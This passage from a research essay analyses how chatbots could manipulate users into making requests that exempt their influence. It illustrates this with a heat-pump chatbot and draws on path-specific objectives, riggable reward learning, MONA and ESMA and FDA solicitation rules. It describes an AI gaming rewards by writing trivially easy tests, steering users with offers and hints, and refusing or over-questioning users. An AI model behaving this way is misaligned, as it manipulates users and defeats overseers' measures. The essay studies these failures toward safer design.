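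That drawback could be severe for questions. Someone who asks where the chatbot got its tariff figures would not have asked if it had said nothing. With silence as the baseline, q would be close to zero for most follow-up questions, and the exemption would cover little beyond the first question. The baseline therefore has to be a chatbot that gives plain answers without offers, hints or menus. This brings back the problem of finding a good reference answer, which the designer now needs at every turn.

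### Giving no credit for the request

Farquhar and colleagues proposed path-specific objectives in 2022. These change what the system learns to maximize and keep the exemption as it is. They are meant for parts of the world the researchers call delicate, such as a person's political beliefs, where it is hard to say what outcome to reward and easy to do harm through deliberate influence. The system may still affect these parts, but training gives it no credit for reward obtained by doing so.

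In simplified notation, the training score for an action a is:

score(a) = U(a, Z_ā)

U is the total reward, Z is the delicate part of the world, and ā is a default action. Z_ā is the value Z would have had if the system had taken the default action. The score is the reward the action would get if it had no effect on Z. The formal definition also subtracts the reward of the default action, but this doesn't change which action is best. Farquhar and colleagues proved that, with this objective, no causal path runs from the action through Z to the reward. By the diagram test from *Agent Incentives*, the system therefore has no instrumental control incentive on Z.

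For the heat-pump chatbot, Z would be the user's request and the default would be a plain answer with no offer. To score the offer, the designer calculates the reward the chatbot would get if it made the offer but only 6% of users went on to ask about the boiler. That reward is 0.06, the same as for waiting. If the offer itself moved beliefs by 0.05, the penalty of 0.15 would lower its score to −0.09, and the chatbot would wait.

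A bad estimate also does less harm under this method. If the designer wrongly thought that 15% of users would have asked, offering and waiting would both score 0.15, so the mistake would not create a reason to prompt. But the estimate must not depend on the chatbot's own actions. If the designer took it from logs of conversations in which the chatbot had already made offers, the incentive to prompt would return.

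One of the experiments exposes a gap in this protection. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the shorter path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path, while an agent with a path-specific objective takes the long one. When the researchers made this second agent act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the now-clear short path. A chatbot trained this way wouldn't offer to persuade a user in order to get a request. But if it made the offer out of habit and the user said yes, it would persuade them without penalty.

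Side effects can also be systematic. In a simulation of a recommender, Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate. Their method slowed the drift in preferences with little loss of accuracy. It didn't stop the drift, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations caused some. The method is safe only if influence that nobody is aiming for tends to be harmless, and the researchers admit this is hard to prove.

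Experiments also can't identify most of these effects once a decision has consequences over several steps. The designer needs to know how a conversation would go if a user saw the offer but then asked only what they would have asked without it, and no experiment can produce such a user. Designers can compute the effect in a simulation or approximate it with extra assumptions, which again makes them dependent on simulated users. They can at least observe requests directly in the transcript, which they can't do with beliefs.

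### Learning what the user wants to know

A chatbot could instead treat what users say as evidence of what they want to know, and earn reward for telling them. It would then have a reason to influence what they say. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem using the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever career that parent names. Banking is worth 10 units of reward and medicine is worth 1.

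Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child can then choose a career by choosing whom to ask, and will ask the mother even if doing so costs 1 unit. Armstrong and colleagues call this learning process riggable. A process is unriggable if the learner's behavior can't change what it will conclude on average:

E[learned reward function | policy] is the same for every policy

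If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because the chance of each career is 50% whichever parent the child asks. But when the parents would disagree, the child's choice of which parent to ask still decides the outcome.

The stronger property is that a process is uninfluenceable, which means that the right reward function depends only on facts about the world and the learner merely discovers them:

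P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), summed over the possible worlds μ

Here R is a reward function and h is everything the learner has done and observed. If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either of them reveals the same fact. Any uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a small grid in which each move carried a penalty of 0.1 units. They took the mother's answer as correct. The standard agent learned its reward from whichever parent it visited first, while the counterfactual agent used what the mother would say if asked.

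| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the agent makes a pointless trip to get an answer it can already predict. In the second, it avoids asking because it can count the money as half right until someone answers.

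The heat-pump chatbot could do both. If it takes "yes" to mean that the user wants advice on the boiler, it will conclude that 60% of users want this advice when it makes the offer and 6% when it doesn't, so the process is riggable. It might also avoid asking users to clarify a vague question if the answer could rule out a profitable reading.

Making the process unriggable wouldn't be enough. Suppose half of users want advice on the boiler, and the chatbot asks, "Would you rather not skip the advice?" If the wording confuses everyone, those who want the advice say no and the others say yes. The chatbot still concludes that half of users want the advice, but it identifies the wrong users. It would gain from the confusion if the users who don't want the advice were easier to persuade.

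The designer could make the process uninfluenceable by defining the user's interest as a fact that existed before the conversation. Accepting an offer would then be weak evidence of that interest, since some people say yes out of politeness. Armstrong and colleagues also show that a designer can make any learning process uninfluenceable with a counterfactual. They imagine telling a system to maximize whatever reward someone will write in an envelope in an hour. The system could write the reward itself. If the instruction instead refers to what someone would have written had the system never been turned on, tampering with the envelope achieves nothing. A counterfactual request applies the same idea to questions.

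The drawback is that the designer has to settle a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable, and users change what they want to know all the time. The essay writer in *DISCOVERLLM*, who found out what tone they wanted by reading drafts, fits this approach only if they already wanted that tone before reading them. If the drafts created the preference, the system had no earlier fact to discover.

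### Scoring each reply separately

An offer increases reward only on a later turn, so a designer could score each reply without counting anything that happens afterwards. This shortens the optimization horizon, the stretch of future reward that training takes into account. Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain why a shorter horizon can either increase or reduce influence.

A short horizon can rule out influence that takes several steps, or leave too little time for influence to be worthwhile, as in a very short interaction with Bob. But it can also hide the later harms of influence. In Carroll and colleagues' news-feed example, clickbait earns more at first and then leaves the user disillusioned. A system with a one-step horizon shows clickbait to any user who isn't yet disillusioned, while one with a longer horizon avoids it until the end. They note that this was one reason YouTube explored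 longer horizons.

Long horizons aren't safe either. For a class of simple cases in which a person can change only once, the researchers proved that a system maximizing the person's ratings as they come in will cause the change if the horizon is long enough and the person would give higher ratings on average afterward.

For the heat-pump chatbot, scoring each reply separately would remove the gain from offers, slanted menus and remarks about heating costs repeated over a winter. It would not stop the chatbot from treating a complaint as a request, because the reward for that comes within the same reply. It could also encourage the chatbot to leave out the warning about small radiators, because the narrower clauses reward the omission immediately. The user may not discover the problem and stop trusting the chatbot until months later, too late to affect that reply's score.

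In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested short horizons on language models. They rewarded each step for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expected it to be later. The model could therefore learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer could recognize as useful. In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code, which the researchers graded on those tests. The model could cheat by writing tests that were correct but trivially easy. This resembles prompting a request, since in both cases an earlier step affects how a later one is judged.

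With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write easy tests, and it scored well on them but badly on separate, high-quality tests. With the short horizon and the same rewards, it scored lower on its own tests and better on the separate ones. The setting was artificial because each task had two steps and the researchers had told the model to start out as a bad programmer so that training could improve it. Still, the result supports the idea that a model won't learn to set up later rewards if training gives it no credit for them.

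The overseer's judgment must not depend on what happens next. In an experiment with loan applications, the researchers replaced that judgment with the results of letting a frozen model finish the task, and the cheating returned. So a company could ask reviewers whether an offer looks helpful, but rating offers by how many users accepted them would restore the incentive to prompt requests. *MONA* also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as flattery, and it may stop a model from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand.

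Some developers are moving in the opposite direction. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a mental-health chatbot trained with predictions of a user's next several messages or of whether the user will return within a set number of days. This training may help a chatbot support people over time, but it could also reward replies for prompting another question.

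### Clarifying questions and warnings

All these methods have to discourage self-serving prompts without discouraging helpful ones. Suppose a user writes, "What should I do about my heating?" and the chatbot asks whether they care most about cost, comfort or emissions. The user says cost. If only 40% of such users would have mentioned cost without being asked, q is 0.40, and the chatbot receives 60% of the honest answer's full penalty of 2.85. The answer then scores −0.71, so the chatbot would score higher if it asked this helpful question and ignored the reply.

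The designer can fix this by including the neutral question in the baseline. The user would then have said "cost" under the baseline too, and the honest answer would score 1. The slanted question about replacing the boiler now or in spring would not be in the baseline, so the chatbot would still incur a penalty for using requests it prompted. The same default would work for a path-specific objective. But someone has to decide which clarifying questions are neutral, which is much easier for heating than for politics.

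Uninfluenceable learning gives a system an incentive to ask neutral questions, because the answers are more informative. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues warn that this can go too far, as when a system forcefully interrogates its user. A milder case would be a chatbot that asks ten questions before quoting a tariff. With a short horizon, by contrast, a chatbot will learn to ask a clarifying question only if an overseer approves of it, because the benefit of asking doesn't come until the next turn.

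Warnings cause trouble because they naturally lead to questions. If the chatbot says that the user's radiators are too small, most people will want to know what new ones cost. Suppose only 10% would have asked that without the warning, and that an answer worth 1 unit moves a belief by 0.50. The chatbot incurs 90% of the 1.50 penalty, or 1.35, so the answer scores −0.35 and the chatbot would decline to give it, even though its own warning had alarmed the user.

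A path-specific objective handles this case better. Once the user has asked, the request is part of the situation, and the chatbot can answer it without penalty. The chatbot had no incentive to issue the warning in order to prompt the question. The same leniency lets a chatbot exploit an offer made out of habit, so a designer who wants to permit the answer has to accept that exploitation too.

Counterfactual requests can also work here if the baseline includes every warning that an honest adviser would give. But there may be many true warnings, and the chatbot could choose the ones that prompt the most profitable questions. A warning that old boilers break down in January would prompt more requests to replace the boiler than a warning about radiators. So the designer has to specify which warnings belong in the baseline.

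### Never counting suggested questions

Under a much simpler rule, a question suggested by the system never qualifies for the exemption, so the designer doesn't have to predict what anyone would have asked. In the boiler example, persuading a user who accepted the offer would score −0.20, as it does without an exemption, and the expected score for prompting would be −0.12.

The rule works best when suggestions are buttons, because the software can record who wrote the words. *Quality Over Clicks* (2026), on query suggestions for online shopping, prints the instructions for a model that writes three clickable follow-up options. The model must write them from the user's perspective and broaden the subject with complementary or exploratory questions, even when the user's intention is clear and specific. Treating a click on one of these options as the user's own request would be very lenient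 toward the system.

But the rule also penalizes helpful suggestions. Suppose the user taps "Are my radiators big enough?" and the true answer is no. An honest answer is worth 1 unit but incurs the same 2.40 penalty as the unrequested warning did, so it scores −1.40. It would score 1 if the user had typed the question and the exemption covered that belief.

The rule is also easy to get around, because a hint such as "It also depends on your radiators" can lead the user to ask a question without suggesting one. Extending the rule to hints would also make it cover the warning about radiators, and the designer would again have to ask what a fair adviser would have said.

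Still, the simple rule seems a sensible default where the company has a stake in the answer, as with sponsored questions. Users lose less there, since they can still type the same question, and a wrong estimate of q is riskier. For a chatbot with nothing to sell, a baseline that includes ordinary helpful suggestions would probably serve users better.

### After months of use

Comparing a conversation with one in which the system behaved differently becomes harder for the designer when the system has been shaping the user's curiosity for months. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) studied people who had very long exchanges with chatbots, in some cases tens of thousands of messages within months. After a message in which either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued on average more than twice as long as after other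 messages. This is only a correlation, and people already attached to the chatbot may have been more likely both to express such feelings and to keep talking. But it is difficult to say what these users would have asked if they had never started talking to a chatbot.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes one version of this risk, "preference laundering", in which a system's own objectives gradually become part of what the user wants, so that the system appears to serve the user's wishes. A request exemption could create the same problem with curiosity by excusing belief changes that the user requested only because of the system's earlier influence.

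Suppose a chatbot's passing remarks raise the share of users who ask about replacing their boiler by half a percentage point a month, from 6% to 12% over a year. If the designer resets the baseline every month, the last month's 12% is compared with 11.5%. Only about 4% of that month's requests then count as prompted, although half would not have occurred without the year of remarks.

A baseline that starts before the user's first conversation avoids this but soon becomes guesswork. The designer would have to predict what the user would be curious about after a year without the chatbot, during which they might have moved house or learned about heat pumps from a neighbor. A company could give a random group a plainer chatbot for a year, but this would show only how requests differ on average. People in that group would also use other AI systems and talk to friends who do, so AI would still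 influence them.

Asking users what they want to hear about doesn't restore the baseline. A user whom the chatbot has made curious about boilers will sincerely say they are interested in them. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about retraining a system on a person's latest preferences, since someone whose preferences the system has locked in may express them again.

Even a perfect record of the user's original interests would be a questionable guide to which requests should count. Carroll and colleagues object that a system that judges everything by how people would have developed without it gives up on helping them develop in better ways. Someone who has spent a year learning about home energy with a chatbot's help may now ask excellent questions they could never have asked before. It would be perverse to exempt fewer of the chatbot's answers because it had taught them well.

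A designer could record how often the chatbot raised each subject unprompted, and reduce the exemption for later questions about the subjects it raised most. This would at least reduce what the chatbot gains from remarking on boilers all winter, and no one would have to estimate how the user's life would have gone without the chatbot. But if the user's boiler broke down in March and they asked whether to replace it, the chatbot would be penalized for answering.

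## Existing rules that depend on who asked

Financial and medical regulators face a similar problem. Firms in these fields may do some things only if a customer asks, so they gain by getting customers to ask. Regulators generally look at what the firm did before the request, which is easier to establish, rather than estimating what each customer would have asked for otherwise.

### Foreign firms and the clients who approach them

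In general, only firms with EU authorization may provide crypto-asset services in the European Union. Article 61 of the EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) makes an exception for foreign firms when clients request a service at their "own exclusive initiative". People in the EU can therefore choose a foreign firm that didn't solicit them first, but they lose MiCA's protections. Article 42 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, contains a similar exception.

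Firms had an obvious reason to stretch this exception, so the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) issued guidelines. In its *Final Report On the guidelines on reverse solicitation* (2024), ESMA tells national regulators to interpret solicitation broadly and the client's initiative narrowly. The guidelines were published on February 26, 2025, and took effect 60 days later, according to Maples Group's *ESMA Reverse Solicitation Guidance MiCA*.

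Solicitation covers promotion by any means, including banner ads, paid influencers, sponsorship of a national championship and efforts to rank higher in one country's search results. An ad can count even if it promotes only the brand. The firm must have meant to reach EU clients or known that it would very likely reach a significant number of them. An independent review doesn't count as solicitation, but only if the firm didn't know about it and did nothing to encourage it.

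A firm can't escape these rules by having clients sign a statement that they approached it first. ESMA treats who approached whom as a question of fact and says that disclaimers "cannot supersede contrary facts". Likewise, a chatbot company wouldn't escape penalties by saying in its terms of service that users had requested everything the chatbot told them. A user's "yes" to an offer is better evidence than a disclaimer, but it doesn't show that the user raised the subject.

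Article 61 also prohibits a firm from using one request to market new types of product. The firm may market products of the same type, but ESMA allows this only in the context of the original transaction. The table adapts some of its examples to the user who asked about running costs.

| What the foreign firm does after a request | Does the exception cover it? | What a chatbot might do |
|---|---|---|
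| Markets a similar crypto-asset during the original transaction | Yes | Compares a second model of heat pump in the same answer |
| Markets the same crypto-asset again a month later | No | Brings up heat pumps again next month |
| Offers "meme coins" to someone buying a token backed by other assets | No | Moves from running costs to energy subsidies |
| Responds to a request for one service with a bundle of several | No | Adds a financing plan and a maintenance contract |
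| Sends a notification two days later about trending assets, including other types | No | Sends a message about what other homeowners are buying |

ESMA also wants firms to define types narrowly. For example, two crypto-assets are of different types if they use different technology or if one is easy to sell and the other isn't. Firms have to judge this themselves, case by case, because an official list would go out of date and the risks of each product can change. A designer deciding which beliefs a question covers would have the same difficulty.

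### Exclusive initiative and counterfactual requests

The word "exclusive" makes this rule much stricter than an exemption for counterfactual requests. In the boiler example, a counterfactual exemption would remove about 10% of the penalty when a user accepts the chatbot's offer. An exclusive-initiative rule would remove none of it, because the chatbot made the offer to every user.

The strict rule is like the rule that suggested questions never count, but it extends to hints, passing remarks and general advertising. Its drawback is that it also excludes requests from people who would have asked without prompting.

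Most of the 35 responses to ESMA's consultation objected to the marketing restrictions, and many argued that such a broad definition would leave no room for genuine requests. ESMA replied that the exception is supposed to be narrow, and that a firm in doubt could turn away new EU clients or block access from the EU. Turning clients away is tolerable in finance because they can go to an authorized firm instead. For a chatbot, the equivalent is refusing to answer, which the request exemption was meant to prevent.

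Although ESMA had warned in October 2023 that the exception was very narrow, a majority of respondents to the consultation still seemed ready to interpret it very liberally. This is evidence of commercial pressure, but it doesn't show that firms actually evaded the rules.

ESMA suggests that regulators detect evasion by surveying consumers, monitoring social media and following up complaints and whistleblower tips. They don't need to suspect a particular firm first. Two respondents proposed capping the number or volume of transactions a firm could attribute to client requests. ESMA declined, partly because staying under a cap wouldn't show that the requests were genuine, but it agreed that a large number could indicate a breach. Developers could also use request rates as a warning sign. If users of one chatbot ask about new boilers far more often than similar users of another, someone should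 check what the first chatbot has been telling its users.

### Doctors who ask about unapproved uses

American drug companies generally may not sell a drug for a use that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) hasn't approved, and promoting such an "off-label" use can be evidence that they intend the drug for that use. But doctors may generally prescribe drugs off-label, and sometimes an off-label use is the standard treatment, so doctors have good reason to want information that the company may not advertise. Since at least 1982, the FDA has let companies provide this information in response to unsolicited requests.

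FDA's *Responding to Unsolicited Requests for Off-Label Information* (2011) defines these as requests from people "completely independent" of the company. A request that the company or its representatives prompted "in any way" is a solicited one. The draft gives eight examples of solicited requests, several of which resemble ways a chatbot could prompt a question:

- A sales representative mentions an unapproved use and invites the doctor to ask for more information. A chatbot does much the same when it says that the answer also depends on the user's radiators and waits to be asked about them.
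- A sign at a company's exhibit announces that a new use for its drug is coming soon. This creates curiosity without inviting anyone to ask, like a chatbot's passing remarks about heating costs.
- A company's website has menus of diseases that lead to prepared answers, some of them about unapproved uses. Here the visitor chooses freely, as users do from a list of suggested questions, but FDA still considers the request solicited.

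Companies have also staged questions. In 2004 the drug company Warner-Lambert agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $430 million over its off-label promotion of the epilepsy drug Neurontin. According to the US Department of Justice, when a speaker at one event planned to make unfavorable remarks, the company planted people in the audience to ask questions that highlighted the drug's benefits. Similarly, if a chatbot logged a complaint about a gas bill as a request for advice on a new boiler, its records would include a question that no independent person had asked.

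### How a company should answer

Even when a request is unsolicited, FDA recommends that the company answer only the specific question and narrow a broad question before replying. If a doctor asks about using a drug during pregnancy in patients with diabetes, the company should generally discuss only that use. But if the drug is known to cause fetal harm in pregnant patients with arthritis, the company should say so, because that risk is relevant to the question. By the same reasoning, a chatbot answering the question about running costs could warn the user about small radiators but couldn't discuss subsidies.

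The answer should be accurate and balanced, with evidence both for and against the use. If other publications have challenged an article's conclusions, the company should send some of those too. It should send complete articles instead of its own summaries, with a prominent statement that the agency hasn't approved the use. This at least lets the doctor check what the company has selected.

FDA also recommends that medical or scientific staff write the answers, with no input from sales and marketing. A chatbot company could similarly keep advertisers' instructions and sales data away from the model that answers questions. It would also have to avoid rewarding that model for sales, since a model rewarded for purchases could learn to sell even without an advertiser's instructions. A separate model, whose reward doesn't depend on the outcome, could decide whether the user had made a request.

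Finally, the company should send the answer privately to the person who asked. If someone asks about an off-label use on a public forum, the company should post only its contact details, a link to the official label and a notice that the use is unapproved. FDA is concerned that a detailed public reply would reach people who hadn't asked and might stay online after it was out of date. It also advises companies not to reply to a public question, such as which drug can treat a certain condition, unless the question names their product.

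FDA acknowledges that other people on a forum may have worse information than the company, so a company's reply can benefit public health. A company that doesn't reply, out of caution, avoids promoting its drug but may leave a false answer uncorrected.

In February 2026, FDA still listed the 2011 document as a draft, not for implementation, and the *CDER Guidance Agenda* (2026) did not include a revised version among the drafts FDA's drug center planned to publish that year. The recommendations aren't binding. A company that answers differently doesn't automatically break the law, but it loses the assurance that FDA won't treat its answer as evidence of intent to sell the drug for the unapproved use.

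### Scientific information nobody requested

FDA's *Communications From Firms to Health Care Providers Regarding Scientific Information* (2025) offers a similar assurance to companies that send health care providers information about unapproved uses without being asked, provided they share scientifically sound publications and explain the limitations. It doesn't cover communications to patients. The agency therefore accepts some influence that nobody requested, but it relies more on the content in those cases.

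If a company prepares its own presentation, it may not use celebrity endorsements, gifts, jingles or emotional appeals unrelated to the science, such as the guidance's example of a basket of puppies. FDA cites research showing that marketing techniques can influence even highly educated medical professionals, regardless of the quality of the information. A doctor's expertise is therefore not enough protection, and most chatbot users know less about heat pumps than doctors know about drugs.

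An earlier draft of the FDA's SIUU guidance objected to "persuasive marketing techniques" in general. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Finalizes Its SIUU Guidance* (2025) reports that the term wasn't well defined and that the agency replaced it with examples after industry feedback. A designer who wanted to exempt only fair methods of persuasion would also have to choose between defining them and listing examples. Examples are easier to apply, but a system in training could find a technique that isn't on the list.

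Some of the examples concern invitations to learn more. A company may write "Click here to access the full article for free!" but not "Click here to start improving your patients' lives today", which assumes that the drug will help. By this standard, a chatbot could offer to compare the costs of a boiler and a heat pump, but could not offer to show the user how much a heat pump would save them.

Under the 2011 draft, though, both invitations would make the resulting request solicited. The two documents are compatible because a company that follows the 2025 guidance doesn't need the doctor to ask. A designer could likewise let a chatbot make neutral offers but judge what follows by the standard for unrequested information. The chatbot could still make many useful suggestions, but a click wouldn't count as permission for a sales pitch.

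The 2025 guidance is final, but it is less clear whether it can be implemented yet. In March 2026, FDA's page still described it as not for current implementation, pending approval of its paperwork requirements. However, FDA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Announcement of Office of Management and Budget Approvals* (2025) had listed the guidance's docket number among recent approvals in September 2025, so the agency may not have updated the page.

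### Rules written for AI

The EU's AI Act gives much less weight to who asked. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behavior. The ban applies when the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A user's request is not a defense. Google DeepMind's definition of manipulation is broader because it also covers failed attempts.

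Recital 29, which helps explain the ban, says that the ban should not affect lawful medical practices, such as psychological treatment, when they follow the applicable law and medical standards, for example on explicit consent. Consent is therefore part of a profession's wider rules, which makes this exception much more demanding than one that depends only on the user having asked a question.

AI companies' rules for their models distinguish between kinds of influence. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how its models should behave, barred the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda. They also directed it to volunteer relevant information and, when asked, to present views from across the spectrum of opinion. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, likewise encourages Claude to volunteer useful information and forbids it to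 manipulate people. By default, Claude should not volunteer its opinions on contested political issues, but it may write a persuasive essay on request, and arguing an assigned side doesn't count as lying.

Under both documents, a request makes little difference to whether the assistant should share a relevant fact, but a much bigger difference to whether it should argue for one side. An influence penalty could likewise exempt relevant facts whether or not the user asked for them, and exempt advocacy only on request. The penalty would then apply to an unrequested argument for energy subsidies but not to the warning about radiators. It could still miss some advocacy because, as with the valet's photos, a system can also advocate by choosing which facts to share.

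### A benchmark that rewards some unrequested influence

HumanAgencyBench shows how these distinctions can conflict. For each of the benchmark's six behaviors, Sturgeon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 3,000 candidate messages from imaginary users, then selected a varied set of 500. Another model, o3, scored the replies of 25 assistants. Three of the behaviors bear on whether the user asked to be influenced.

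| Behavior | What the imaginary user does | What earns a high score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid Value Manipulation | States an unusual value and describes a decision it affects | Helping without steering the user away from the value | 42.1% |
| Correct Misinformation | Writes a paragraph containing one false claim, without asking for anything | Correcting the claim | 39.6% |
| Defer Important Decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision | Leaving the decision to the user | 39.2% |

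An assistant that influenced people only when they asked, and then did whatever they asked, might do well on the first behavior but would do badly on the other two. Sturgeon and colleagues want assistants to support people's ability to shape their own lives, so they reward an assistant for correcting a false belief unasked and penalize it for making a major decision when asked. People can't shape their lives well if they act on false beliefs or hand major decisions to a chatbot after a single message.

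Results varied widely by developer. Anthropic's models averaged 25.1% on avoiding value manipulation, the lowest of any developer, and 59.5% on deferring important decisions. xAI's models averaged 52.0% and 17.8% on the same measures. One explanation is that Anthropic's models were more willing to push back, whether or not it helped the user. But xAI's models also did best at correcting misinformation, at 50.6%, so a general willingness to disagree can't fully explain these differences.

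The other developers' models typically replied without repeating the false claim or mentioning it. A penalty on unrequested belief change would encourage this omission, even though the user would be better off if the model corrected the claim.

The scores depend on judgments about which people disagree. Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people rate some of the same replies. o3's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement, while individual people's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32. The models are also more than a year old. Each test consists of a single message, so the benchmark can't show whether an assistant steers someone gradually or prompts the questions it later answers.

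### Applying the rules to a daily assistant

The financial and medical rules both require that the request be independent of the firm, the response be narrow in scope, and the firm keep records. The medical guidance adds that the answer should be neutral. These tests assume fairly distinct requests, such as a doctor's letter or a client's first order. An assistant that talks to the same person every day might receive thousands of requests, many of them about something it said earlier.

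The rule's narrow scope would also suit an exemption for requested belief change, especially ESMA's attention to time. ESMA's advisory group suggested ten days as a reasonable period for further offers, and the draft guidelines used a month as an example of too long. ESMA declined to set a fixed limit because circumstances differ, but it distinguished between continuing a service the client requested, which has no time limit, and using the relationship to market something new.

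That distinction would help with a standing instruction such as "Keep me informed about heat pumps". The assistant could keep reporting price changes for as long as the user wanted, but the instruction wouldn't cover using the reports to argue for energy subsidies. If the user's boiler broke down and they asked about replacements, that would be a new request with its own scope.

The medical rule about private answers needs a different interpretation for chatbots. A chatbot's answer usually reaches only the person who asked, but the assistant may remember it and raise the subject again months later, when the same user hasn't asked. A designer could let the assistant use its memory to answer new questions without treating an old question as permission to reopen the subject.

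The standard of neutral content also carries over, but someone has to assess neutrality across many conversations, because an assistant could give a fair answer every time and still mention heat pumps in half of its answers about household budgets. FDA notes that even small gifts can have undue influence within a sustained relationship. A user who has relied on an assistant for a year may likewise give its recommendations more weight than a stranger's, although daily help isn't a gift in the same sense. Checking one reply for emotional appeals would miss this influence.

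Independence is the hardest test to apply. In the example where a chatbot mentions heating costs for a year, half of the users who then ask about a new boiler would have asked anyway, but a rule against prompting "in any way" would deny the exemption for all of them. Read literally, that rule would also exclude most follow-up questions, as would a baseline of silence. The FDA tells companies to record follow-up questions but doesn't explain when a company's own answer makes a follow-up question count as solicited.

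A workable version would not treat a question as the user's own if the assistant had recently raised the subject without a good reason connected to an earlier request. A question about where the tariff figures came from would count, because the assistant had to give the figures to answer the user, but a question that followed the assistant's unrelated remark about old boilers would not. This would still exclude some people who would have asked anyway, so the assistant should be able to answer them plainly under the standard for unrequested facts.

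Record-keeping is the easiest requirement to meet, because a chatbot company can store every message. The FDA asks companies to record who made the request, what it was, what the company sent in reply and any follow-up questions. A chatbot company would also need to record what the chatbot said and the suggestions it displayed before the request, since a log that began with the user's question would make every request look independent. Auditors could then compare how often different assistants raised a subject and how often users asked about it afterward. But these logs would contain a year of someone's questions about money, health and relationships, and a company could use them to work out which suggestions that person was most likely to accept.
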